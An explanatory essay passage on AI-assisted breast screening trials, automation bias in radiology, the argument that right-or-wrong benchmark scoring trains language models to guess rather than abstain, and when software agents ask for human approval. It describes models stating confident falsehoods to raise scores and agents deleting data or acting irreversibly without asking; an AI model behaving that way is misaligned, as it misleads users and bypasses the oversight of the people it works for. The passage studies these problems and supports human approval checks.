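Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds, so they include cancers that screening missed. The difference in their rate could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers. That range met the trial's goal of ruling out a 20% increase. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers.

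The trial measured what doctors did with the software, including any tendency to trust it too much. It does not show how much of the benefit came from the sorting and how much from the marks. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial supports using a network to direct human attention but provides little evidence about letting it clear women on its own.

England is now testing a similar arrangement on a larger scale. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes a three-year study of nearly 700,000 women that will test whether most images need only one specialist instead of two. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* gives the launch date as 23 November.

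### When the doctor sees the machine's opinion

Seeing the software's result first may affect a doctor's judgement. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver disease, warns that showing the result directly can bias radiologists without their noticing, while senior radiologists may stick to their own view. To avoid such bias, Leibig and colleagues designed their system to hide its result on referred examinations and to show the safety net only after the radiologist has decided.

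Showing radiologists the software's opinion while they read the images can still help. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a test in which software support raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. The average reading time barely changed.

A warning helps only if the doctor knows how to act on it. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested ConfiDx, a language model trained to point out when the evidence for a diagnosis is incomplete. Medical experts first diagnosed 200 cases. The model disagreed with 28 of their 38 wrong diagnoses and only 14 of their 162 right ones, so disagreement was a good sign of an error. With the model's help, the experts' diagnoses became hardly more accurate, but the experts got better at recognising and explaining uncertainty,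 which could lead a doctor to order another test.

Radiologists are in a much better position than drivers to use an alert. They have just studied the image when the alert appears, and they took a median of 99 seconds on examinations with a safety-net rating. A driver in a Level 3 car may be looking at a phone and have less than ten seconds.

### Why language models guess

A language model generates text piece by piece, choosing each piece using probabilities it calculates from the text so far. It can continue any prompt, and one possible continuation is "I don't know", so in principle it can abstain without a separate monitor. But models often write something plausible and false instead, which researchers call a hallucination.

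Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace this to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. They compare writing true statements with an easier task, recognising them. Take a mixture of half true and half false statements, and call a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The share of statements that this sorts wrongly is the misclassification rate. Kalai and colleagues prove that

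share of false output ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of true statements / number of false ones) − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration, which they expect to be small after pretraining. Birthdays that never appear in the training text follow no pattern, so sorting them is a coin flip and the misclassification rate is close to 50%. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, which makes the second term tiny. The bound is then close to 100%, so almost every such birthday that the model states will be wrong. An earlier analysis, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), had already derived limits of this kind. For instance, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

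This does not make hallucinations inevitable. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, and the second stage of training could teach a model to abstain where it has nothing to go on. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If p is the probability that a guess is right, then

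expected score of a guess = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score of "I don't know" = 0

Any guess with a slight chance of being right is therefore worth making. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays at random will score about 3 points, make 997 false statements, and rank above a model that answers "I don't know" every time.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests. Nine score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth uses a scale from 1 to 10, but may still rate "I don't know" below an answer that contains invented facts.

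Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. This is Chow's rule written as an exam instruction.

| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at p = 80% | Expected score at p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
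| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 | −6.0 |

(Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for 75% as 2, but their formula gives 3.) Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, and the other guesses and gets 10 right. With ordinary scoring, the guesser wins 70 to 60. With a target of 75%, the guesser scores −20 and the abstainer still scores 60.

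### Objections to the scoring argument

The argument shows what would raise a model's score, but not what caused its behaviour. Developers can reward abstention in their own training regardless of how public tests are scored. The best evidence would be an experiment that trained the same model twice, with and without a penalty for wrong answers, and compared how often it guessed. Kalai and colleagues rely instead on mathematics and their survey of tests. Their explanation is plausible because developers compete on these tests, but it doesn't show how much of the problem new scoring would solve.

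A penalty also works only if the model is more confident in its good guesses than in its bad ones. A model that has learned a common misconception may assign it 99% confidence and state it under any of the targets in the table. The deer labelled "cyclist" with high confidence is the same kind of error.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several other limits:

- A biography can contain thirty claims, of which two are false. Right, wrong and "I don't know" are too coarse for such an answer.
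- The right penalty depends on the use. An invented drug dose does more harm than an invented film title, but a general test has to pick one number.
- Some questions are ambiguous. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, the best response is a question, and the scoring has no place for one.

Letting a model search the internet reduces hallucinations, but when the search finds nothing, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess. A better model can also avoid an error without abstaining. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, counted them correctly.

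DeepSeek-V3 also gave three different wrong dates when Kalai and colleagues asked it three times for Kalai's birthday, despite being told to answer only if it knew. They ran this test in May 2025, and newer models have since replaced DeepSeek-V3, so the example doesn't show how common the problem is today. Measuring that requires counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

Kalai and colleagues propose checking whether a model adjusts its answers to the stated target, which they call behavioural calibration. In an invented test of 100 questions, a model might answer 90 of them at a target of 50% and get 72 right, then answer only 50 at a target of 90% and get 48 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 80% to 96%, so it is adjusting to the target. A model that answered the same 90 questions at both targets would not be.

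### Agents that should ask first

A software agent is a language model that can act, for example by changing files, sending messages or buying things. Instead of making a takeover request, it can ask a person to approve a step before taking it. Waiting is usually safe, as it is with a medical scan, but some wrong steps can't be undone.

The scoring problem extends to agents. SWE-bench, one of the benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' survey, scores a model's software repairs only by whether they pass a set of tests. An agent that stops to ask what the user wants gets no credit for the question. Training agents on tasks scored this way would reward them for going ahead without asking.

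Under Chow's rule, an agent should weigh both its confidence and the possible damage when deciding whether to ask for approval. Suppose the time lost by asking counts as a loss of 1. An agent that is 90% sure about renaming a file should go ahead if a mistake would mean a loss of 5. An agent that is 99.9% sure about deleting a database should still ask if a mistake would mean a loss of 10,000.

As with a driver, asking a person helps only if they notice the problem. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may overlook the one bad step, so asking too often can make human approval a less reliable check.

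An agent that is wrongly certain a deletion is harmless has no reason to ask a person first. Engineers can add a fixed rule outside the model that blocks certain actions, such as deleting data or sending money, until a person approves them. The rule applies even when the model has no doubt, but it covers only the dangers the engineers thought of, and the person still has to understand what they are approving. Experiments are needed to measure how often agents ask at the right moment without such a rule, because neither the scoring argument nor the evidence from radiology shows this.
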